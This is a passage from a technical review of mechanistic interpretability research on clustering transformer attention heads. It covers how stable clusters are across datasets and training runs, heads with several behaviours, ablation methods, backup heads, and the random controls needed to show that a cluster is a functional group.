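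Heads can be stable across datasets without having a detectable effect on the model's answers. For questions about position, the lists of heads for comics and photographs shared 91 heads when attention was measured from the question and 80 when it was measured from the last token. Kadir and Sonntag hid the image from each shared set and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about other photographs. Hiding it from the 91 heads lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.036 more than hiding it from random heads, while hiding it from the 80 had no detectable effect.

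Some kinds of head also seem to depend more on the task than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. For each of seven datasets, it lists the top 3% of heads for each of three kinds: induction heads, heads that recognise the task from the examples' labels, and heads that work out the answer for the new item. Heads of the last kind overlapped less between datasets than those of the other two. This makes sense if different tasks share a format but need different information from the item.

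### Clusters that changed between image datasets

Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) tested clusters directly in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They clustered the heads of two versions of DINOv2, an image model that divides each picture into small patches. The small version has 72 heads and the base version has 144.

For each head and image, they recorded the largest attention weight from a special summary token to any patch. They correlated these values between every pair of heads across the images, then applied spectral clustering, which treats the correlations as links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak. They did this with 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and again with the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-100.

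CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gave similar two-cluster splits, with most heads from the last few layers in one cluster and the remaining heads in the other. In the base model, the late-layer cluster contained no heads from the first ten layers on CIFAR-100, but it included a few from the middle layers on ImageNet.

When the base model's heads were grouped into three clusters, the third cluster contained heads from the last three layers on CIFAR-100, but individual heads scattered throughout the network on ImageNet. Using only one dataset could therefore have led someone to describe a third kind of head that the other dataset didn't support.

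Książek and colleagues conclude that the broad division generalises while the detailed assignments depend on the dataset, though they describe these differences as slight. They don't report an agreement score or compare random halves of one dataset, so the size of the change is unclear. Sampling noise is probably small with so many images. A more likely problem is that the heads form only two main groups, so the position of a third cut could depend on minor details of the data.

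Their signature also ignores where a head attends, so two heads that attend to different parts of an image count as similar if their strongest weights rise and fall on the same images. Clusters based on where heads attend might be either more or less stable.

### One head with several behaviours

A head can move between clusters even though the rules it follows haven't changed. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present Anthropic's tool for examining one head across a wide range of text. One of their examples is an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It has three distinct behaviours:

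- **Years.** The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words.** The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
- **Line breaks.** The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behaviour already known.

An average signature blurs the three together. Take two invented texts, counting only the tokens at which the head does one of these things:

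| | Prose | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Split words and years | 95% | 40% |
| Line breaks | 5% | 60% |
| Distance to the previous line break | 40 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Previous-token score | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Mean attention distance | 3.0 | 6.4 |

On prose, the head would join the previous-token heads. On poems, it would probably join a group that reads from further back.

To check that the behaviours were distinct inside the model, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis separately to the query, key and output vectors. The three behaviours formed separate groups in all three plots. The researchers treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, partly because groups can look separate in ways that don't affect the head's attention. They also chose this head because its behaviours separated clearly, so most heads may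 be harder to divide.

Even a description of a single behaviour can be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit.

Heads with several behaviours seem to be common. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly produces the next item in a sequence but also helps with acronyms and with numbers that must be greater than an earlier one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into simpler features and looks at which features come from each head. It estimates that over 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks, although a table in the paper gives the share with several behaviours as 81.9% (118 of 144 heads).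 The share depends on what counts as one task, and the paper describes the distinction between heads with one behaviour and heads with several as a spectrum.

### Clustering patterns instead of heads

Clustering a head's individual attention patterns avoids this blurring, because the head can then belong to several clusters. Katzy and colleagues did this for the StarCoder2 code models with AP-MAE, an autoencoder that learns to describe attention patterns by filling in their missing parts.

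They treat each pattern as a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with one pixel for each pair of tokens. They take the logarithm of the weights, because otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention dominate the reconstruction error. They then cut the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, discard those that the causal mask leaves empty, and hide half of the rest. A vision transformer learns to reconstruct the hidden squares. After training on 72 million patterns, its encoder can summarise any pattern as 512 numbers.

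The researchers collected attention patterns by running 10,000 inputs through each model for each of 11 tasks, such as predicting a variable name, a number or a closing bracket in Java code. One task used random tokens instead of code. They then clustered each head's patterns separately with UMAP and HDBSCAN.

In the smallest model (3 billion parameters), most heads had only a few clusters. The number varied much more in the 7-billion model, where many heads in the later layers produced a wide variety of patterns. The 15-billion model had fewer such heads, though some remained. Katzy and colleagues describe a trend towards more variety with size, but the largest model doesn't fit a steady increase.

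The clusters carry some information about whether the model's answer is correct. Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this using only the cluster of each head's current pattern. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 55% to 70%, depending on the task. The patterns also varied with the kind of input. Square-shaped structures appeared on code but were absent from the patterns they examined on random tokens.

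However, the number of clusters can differ from the number of behaviours. Some clusters may be artefacts of UMAP. The autoencoder also describes each image as a whole, and similar square structures at different scales ended up in different clusters. Each head is clustered separately, so cluster 2 of one head has no relation to cluster 2 of another. Grouping the heads would require a further step, such as describing each head by how often it produces each pattern in a shared set.

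### A narrow behaviour that proved general

A head that behaves differently on different texts may still have only one function. Luger and colleagues also examined a head that earlier research had linked to choosing answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, none of the examples with the head's strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model classified a text's sentiment and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers.

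This time, principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud with no separate groups. The head always copied the content at the token it attended to, but how it chose that token varied. In each example, it matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to repeat such content.

The signals for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. This suggests that the head performs a single general operation. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess but aren't fully convinced, since they looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

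Clustering each task separately could therefore put this head in three groups when it belongs in one. The line-width head has the opposite problem, because pooling all the texts gives it one signature when it has three behaviours. Comparing clusters across tasks can show that a head's signature changes, but finding out why requires looking at individual tokens.

Specially written prompts can also make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, one mid-layer head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

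### Retrained copies of the same model

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models to find out whether the same heads appear in every training run. They used 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers and trained each one 50 times from different random starting weights, except for the two designs based on GPT-2 small, which they trained 5 times each.

They chose one copy of each design as a reference and compared its heads with those in the same layer of every other copy. If s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads i and j, averaged over 100 prompts, then the stability of head i is

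stability(i) = average over the other copies of maxⱼ s(i, j)

For example, if a head's best match has a similarity of 0.9 in one copy and 0.6 in another, its stability is 0.75.

In a design with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The other deep designs had a similar dip around the middle layers, and the dip was larger in deeper models. When a head could match a head in any layer, the scores rose slightly. Most heads still matched one in the same layer, but matches for heads in the middle layers spread more into neighbouring layers.

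These scores are difficult to interpret because a good match is easier to find in some layers than in others. If all the heads in a layer have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, any of them will be a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the early and late layers were more alike than heads in the middle layers, so part of the dip may occur because the middle heads differ more from one another. Attention sinks could add to the problem by making most patterns similar. Reporting how much better the best match is than the average candidate would help.

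Stability scores also depend on prompt length, and fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Part of the drop is automatic. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is identical in every head. That is one row in five for a five-token prompt, but only one in fifty for a fifty-token prompt.

Training with AdamW, a version of the standard Adam algorithm that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable than training with Adam. It barely changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The other eight designs had only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1, so their correlations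 are not informative.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. They used a different similarity score for the residual stream, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result would help explain how copies with different heads can produce similar text.

These results don't measure whether clusters persist, because two separately trained copies of a model could have the same kinds of head in similar proportions even if few heads matched closely. In the small model that Wang and colleagues mapped, for example, different heads performed induction in each copy, but the maps of tokens looked much the same.

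Researchers can also compare when a kind of head develops. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked previous-token heads through the training of several copies of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads developed most similarly in copies of the same size. In larger models, they appeared earlier and their attention to the previous token reached a higher peak. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly tracked heads that may help the model interpret ambiguous words, using nine copies of Pythia-14M at 154 points in training.

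### Different models

Comparing different models is harder because they can have different numbers of layers and heads, and different tokenizers. One solution is to cluster each model separately and check whether the same kinds of cluster appear. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* did this for the brain-matched heads of its 17 models. It compared the average pattern of each model's three largest clusters with two templates fixed in advance, one for repetition and one for novelty, and counted a correlation of at least 0.50 as a match.

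They also checked whether the clusters contained the same heads as the groups made by comparing each head directly with a template. The average overlap was about 0.74 for both templates, and the two methods gave exactly the same heads in only 4 of the 17 models. The same kind of head can therefore recur across models, but exactly which heads are included depends on the method.

Książek and colleagues placed the heads of both DINOv2 models on one plot, which was possible because every head had processed the same images. Most heads of the larger model were near heads of the smaller one, but the plot captured only 14% of the variance.

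Katzy and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on attention patterns from one StarCoder2 model could reconstruct patterns from the other two. The reconstruction error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 on the model it was trained on and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on the others. The three models therefore produce similar patterns, but they belong to the same family, and the test doesn't show whether their heads would form similar clusters.

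A few heads appear to recur across tasks and models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a small set of "universal heads" in all the Llama models it tested and in two Qwen models. Removing these heads damaged performance on many tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of them attends almost entirely to the start marker. The universal heads were usually in the first or second layer. They also tended to be among the last heads in their layer, which is odd because the numbering should be arbitrary. This is possibly because some of the models were derived from others, in which case they are not independent examples.

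Data for wider comparisons are now easy to obtain. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the interpretability site Neuronpedia had applied HeadVis to more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. They used the same text dataset, the Pile, for every model. This makes the models easier to compare, but testing whether the resulting clusters depend on the Pile will require running the models on other text.

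## Whether a cluster of heads is a functional group

A cluster can stay the same across prompts and training runs and still contain heads that have different functions. To find out whether it is a functional group, researchers have to change the heads and measure the effect on the model's answers.

### Same attention, different jobs

The best-known examples of functional groups come from a small grammar task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.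 The researchers found 26 heads that account for most of this behaviour and sorted them into seven classes.

Three "name mover" heads attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" attend to the same names but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this in the weights by measuring how often a head that attends to a name would put that name among its top five predictions. All three name movers did so for over 95% of names. The negative name movers reached 98% after the researchers reversed the sign of their output. A signature built from attention alone could easily group all five heads together, although two of them lower the score that the other three raise.

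One of the two negative heads, head 7 in layer 10, does much the same thing on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

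The task also has heads that attend to different tokens but serve the same step. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to "went", the word after it. Both write a signal that "John" is a repeat, and another class of heads uses that signal to reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Clustering by attention would separate the duplicate-token heads from the induction heads.

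Wang and colleagues established these links with path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to one later component. The resulting change in the answer shows how much the head contributes through that route.

### Removing heads

Most tests of clusters use ablation, which replaces a head's whole output. The main variants differ in the replacement:

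| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | zeros |
| Mean | the head's average output over a set of reference texts |
| Resample | the head's output on another text, usually with a key detail changed |
| Optimal | the constant that does least harm to the model's predictions |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, because there is no reason to think that the head's neutral output is zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation by splitting the output into its average and how far it deviates from that average on the current text. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 5 and is 6 on this text. Zero ablation removes all 6, while mean ablation removes only 1. If later layers rely on the constant 5, zero ablation will do damage even when the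 head carries no information about the text.

The choice of texts to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name was repeated.

The type of ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. *Thinking Sparks!*, however, found that the versions of mean ablation it tested often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

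An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. By that point the output matrix has mixed the heads, so the slice contains a bit of every head. On a word-copying task, the faulty and correct methods gave almost uncorrelated rankings of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (a correlation of 0.06), and their top five heads did not overlap.

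Huang also shows why accuracy can be a poor measure of damage. GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. In both cases, damage can still lower the log-probability of the right answer.

### When other heads compensate

Removing important heads sometimes has surprisingly little effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers and found that the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight backup heads made up most of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

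To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, so the backups are specific to the name movers. Holding the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal of the name movers, sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

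Negative heads compensate in another way, by suppressing less when the name movers no longer promote "Mary" and there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two negative heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) followed both processes in Pythia-410M by removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the context. The backup response grew and the suppression weakened, and almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal.

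Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They vary the strength λ of an important component's signal, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. The contribution of a later component then follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. The component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is removed. Someone who only compared the model before and after an ablation might think a backup had become active, but the component followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other small components in four models. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the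 signal.

The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, which is good evidence for a gradual response. But most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because they write words related to truth. Three of the ten IOI heads didn't fit, and some backups may still be close to dormant in the intact model.

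On either account, removing heads one at a time is a bad way to test whether a cluster is a functional group. Kadem and Zheng note that when two components do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both has a large one. So each head in a real functional group can look useless when removed alone. Researchers need to remove the whole cluster, and even then backup components outside it may compensate for some of the loss.

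### The clusters in BERT-large

Guan and colleagues removed whole clusters of heads from BERT-large, using the four clusters that k-means had found, and tested the model on the SQuAD reading questions without retraining it. They also tried replacing each cluster's attention with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight. The intact model's accuracy was 82.85%.

| Cluster | Heads | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with uniform attention |
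|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Dense | 100 | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42% | 53.17% |

Guan and colleagues concluded that the diagonal heads, which attend to nearby tokens, are the most important and that the vertical heads, which attend to special tokens, are insignificant. The last column complicates the second conclusion. Removing the vertical heads lowers performance by 1.4 points, but making them attend evenly lowers it by almost 30. This is probably because a head adds very little while it attends to a separator, whereas with uniform attention it adds an average of the whole text to every token.

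The vertical heads also matter more when other heads are missing. Removing them after the dense-and-vertical heads lowers accuracy from 73.33% to 56.87%, a loss of 16.5 points, compared with 1.4 when only the vertical heads are removed. Perhaps the two clusters can partly compensate for each other, or a model that has already lost some heads is more easily damaged by losing others.

The experiments had no random controls. The number of heads removed can't fully explain why accuracy collapsed without the diagonal heads, because removing the dense cluster, which is almost the same size, lowered accuracy by only 3 points. The heads' location might explain it, since the diagonal heads are spread over almost all layers and the dense heads are mostly in the early ones. A better comparison would remove 102 other heads, with the same number from each layer as the diagonal cluster. If accuracy still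 collapsed, the cause would be losing a quarter of the heads throughout the network, regardless of what those heads attended to.

The vertical cluster has 51 heads, half as many as the diagonal cluster, and most of them are in later layers. Removing them lowered the score by about 1.4 points. If removing 51 random heads from the same layers lowered it by about as much, the drop could not be attributed to vertical attention.

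Controls of this kind would show whether the diagonal cluster is unusually important, but not whether its heads all do the same job. Guan and colleagues' features barely distinguish a previous-token head from a next-token head, so the cluster could contain both.

### Clustering as a proposal and ablation as the test

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) added random controls to this kind of test. Xu ran 2,000 texts through each model and recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position in each text. A head counted as "on" for a text if that weight was above the head's own median. The method therefore compares when heads focus sharply, regardless of what they focus on.

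Xu then linked two heads if knowing the state of one helped predict the state of the other, given the states of all other heads. The link strengths come from a pairwise Ising model, fitted with one logistic regression per head. Spectral clustering divided the network into communities.

From each clustering, Xu chose one community for testing, favouring those that were well separated and whose heads had the same known type of attention. The test, which Xu calls closure, sets the community's outputs to zero and compares the damage with that from five random sets of the same size. The table gives the rise in loss, with the average and standard deviation for the random sets:

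| Model and text | Heads | Rise in loss | Random sets | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | 2.69 | 1.47 ± 0.60 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | 0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | pass |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | fail |

Four of the five communities passed, one of them weakly. In Pythia on natural text, the loss hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 28% to 21% and the score of the correct token fell sharply.

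In OLMoE, Xu found a cluster of heads that was a real statistical pattern but wasn't useful for the predictions tested. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the 64 "expert" blocks in each layer. Clustering the heads using all the natural texts together recovered almost none of the known attention types. Xu then grouped the texts by the experts they used, and one group gave clusters that matched those types clearly better than random groupings of the texts did. But removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on texts from the other groups.

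The four passes are less secure than they look. Only the two tests on synthetic text drew their random sets from the same layers as the community, and there the damage was only about two standard deviations above the random sets' average. On natural text, the random sets came from the whole model, while the communities came from the first two to four layers, where heads may be more important in general. The OLMo result is 36 standard deviations above the random sets' average mainly because the five sets happened to have such similar effects.

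Five random sets are also too few. Even if none of them does as much damage as the community, a simple ranking gives a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17. The five-head community in OLMo was in a layer of 16 heads, so Xu could have tested all 462 sets of five drawn from the other 11 heads.

Another problem with the synthetic task is that OLMo got only 1% of the answers right before any removal. Removal raised its loss from 9.47 to 11.33 and Pythia's from 9.92 to 12.61, while guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. A model that does worse than guessing seems generally disrupted, so these two results are weak evidence of whether the communities perform the intended task.

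Xu's results from earlier in training show more directly that a head's attention pattern doesn't always match its function. After 512 training steps, Pythia 1B had heads that already attended very selectively to the previous token, but removing them didn't hurt its predictions. In OLMo 1B after 1,000 steps, the heads that would later attend to the first token showed no preference for it yet, but removing them already reduced accuracy by much more than removing random heads.

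### Heads that resemble brain responses

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (September 2026) tested clustered attention profiles in 17 models. People and models completed eight types of sequence. In AAABAAA, for example, the next symbol is B. The researchers looked for heads whose outputs differed between the types in the same way as the electrical signals from people's frontal scalp.

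They clustered the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B by where the heads attended in the sequence. Nine "novelty" heads attended mostly to the symbol that appears only once, and seven "repetition" heads attended to repeated symbols. The other four resembled both groups. To test these profiles, the researchers ranked all of a model's heads by similarity to each cluster's average and removed them in that order. They did the same with two other rankings and compared each with removing random heads:

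| Ranking used for removal | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Measured contribution to the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Similarity to brain signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Similarity to the repetition cluster | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Similarity to the novelty cluster | at most 0.3 points | any share tested |

Removing the novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% without the 800 most novelty-like heads, but to below 50% without 800 random ones. The novelty heads were no more important on eight other tasks. Yet the heads that contributed most to the right answer also tended to attend to the odd symbol, so where a head attends doesn't show whether the model uses the information from that position.

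The repetition heads contributed to accuracy, but possibly not in the way their profile suggests. Heads with this profile also tended to represent the abstract type of sequence, so they might supply this information to later heads. Removing 130 of them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the sequence type perfectly from the later heads' outputs.

These results are a strong reason not to infer a head's function from its attention profile, with two reservations. First, on average, 47% of all heads matched the novelty profile closely enough to count as novelty heads, which is too many for the label to describe one kind of head. Second, the random sets matched the removed novelty heads in number but not in layer. If novelty heads are concentrated in layers that matter little for the task, removing random heads would hurt performance more for that reason alone.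 The researchers recommend layer-matched controls.

### Testing similarity scores against known classes

The IOI task offers another way to test a grouping, because researchers already know what many of its heads do. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* checks whether heads in the same class have similar weights. A head's query, key, value and output matrices each span a subspace, the set of directions that the head can read from or write to. The projection kernel measures how far two subspaces overlap:

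PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two planes that share a line and otherwise meet at 60° score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. In GPT-2 small, each subspace has 64 dimensions out of 768, so identical subspaces score 64 and random ones score about 5.3.

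The researchers ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by this score, using one type of matrix at a time. A pair from the same class outranked another pair 81% of the time. Average precision, which is roughly the share of same-class pairs near the top of the list, was only 0.047. That is far better than chance, since only 15 of the 10,296 pairs are pairs of induction heads, for example. The best of the four other scores they tested reached 0.038. But about 95% of the pairs near the top would come from different classes, so weight similarity is a clue to a head's class but far from enough to assign one.

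The labels are also imperfect. The researchers added heads with high attention scores to the original previous-token and induction classes, so part of the test compares weights with attention behaviour rather than with a function that an intervention has confirmed. Each head has only one label, although head 7 in layer 10 is a negative name mover that also has a high induction score. The name movers, their backups and the negative heads are all in late layers, so some of their similarity may come from depth.

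The projection kernel can also compare the directions one head writes to with the directions a later head reads from, which may be a better way to find functional groups. One of the highest scores is between a head that suppresses attention to the repeated name and the name mover it influences. These two heads work closely together, but a map that groups heads by similarity could place them far apart.

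### Shared layers and shared keys

Heads in the same layer receive the same input, which could make them behave alike even if they have different jobs. One check is to randomly swap heads between clusters within each layer, so that every cluster keeps the same number of heads from each layer, and then recalculate the average similarity inside the clusters. If the similarity hardly falls, the clusters mostly reflect layers. The heads in a cluster could still share a job, because a head's job can determine its layer. For instance, an induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it relies on.

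In many recent models, heads can also be alike because they share keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which *PeekKV* (2026) describes as standard in models such as Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, several heads share one set of keys and values and differ only in their queries and output matrices. If a token's key matches every query in the group, all the heads in the group will attend to that token. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* found that in a model with 2.5 billion parameters, heads that shared keys and values were visibly more similar than other heads.

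Llama-3-8B has 32 heads per layer in groups of four that share keys, so two random heads from the same layer share keys about 10% of the time (3 in 31). If half the same-layer pairs in a cluster share keys, the architecture probably explains much of the cluster. Researchers can then exclude the pairs that share keys and check whether the remaining pairs are still unusually similar. Weight comparisons need the same care, because heads that share a key matrix automatically get the maximum projection-kernel score for keys.

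### Controls that separate the explanations

If removing a cluster damages the model, each rival explanation needs its own comparison:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Removing that many heads would do damage anywhere | random sets of the same size |
| The cluster is in important layers | random sets with the same number of heads from each layer |
| The heads share keys and values | random sets that also take the same number of heads from each shared group |
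| The damage is general | the same removal on an unrelated task |
| The heads looked important by chance | texts that played no part in choosing them |

Huang's experiment shows that the answer can depend on the control. Removing the five heads that mattered most for copying, chosen on half of the examples, lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.41 on the other half. Removing random heads lowered it by 0.03, or 0.05 when they came from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen heads. But removing the chosen heads also affected the addition problems. The damage to copying beyond the damage to addition was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.08), and the difference was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.27). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, while GPT-2 small's induction heads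 are mainly in the middle to late layers. So the heads whose removal hurts copying most may not be the ones that do the copying.

Huang could use 1,000 random sets because each set's result was an average of the effects of removing its heads one at a time. That works for comparing individual heads, but it misses compensation, where one head makes up for the loss of another. A test of a cluster therefore has to remove all the heads in each random set at once.

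Matching a control set to a cluster by layer is difficult when the cluster fills most of a layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads with unusually concentrated attention and, as a control, the same number of other heads from each layer. In some late layers, more than half the heads were in the selected set, so too few others remained for the control. If the selected set contains 60% of a layer, a control of the same size has to include a third of the selected heads. This overlap makes a small difference between the effects of removing the two sets hard to interpret.

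A cluster that passes all these controls is important for the task, but its heads may still have different functions. For example, a cluster containing both the name movers and the heads that steer them would probably pass. To test for a shared function, researchers can compare which tasks are damaged by removing each head, or use path patching to see which later heads each one affects and in which direction. The direction distinguishes a name mover from a negative name mover, even when both attend to "Mary".
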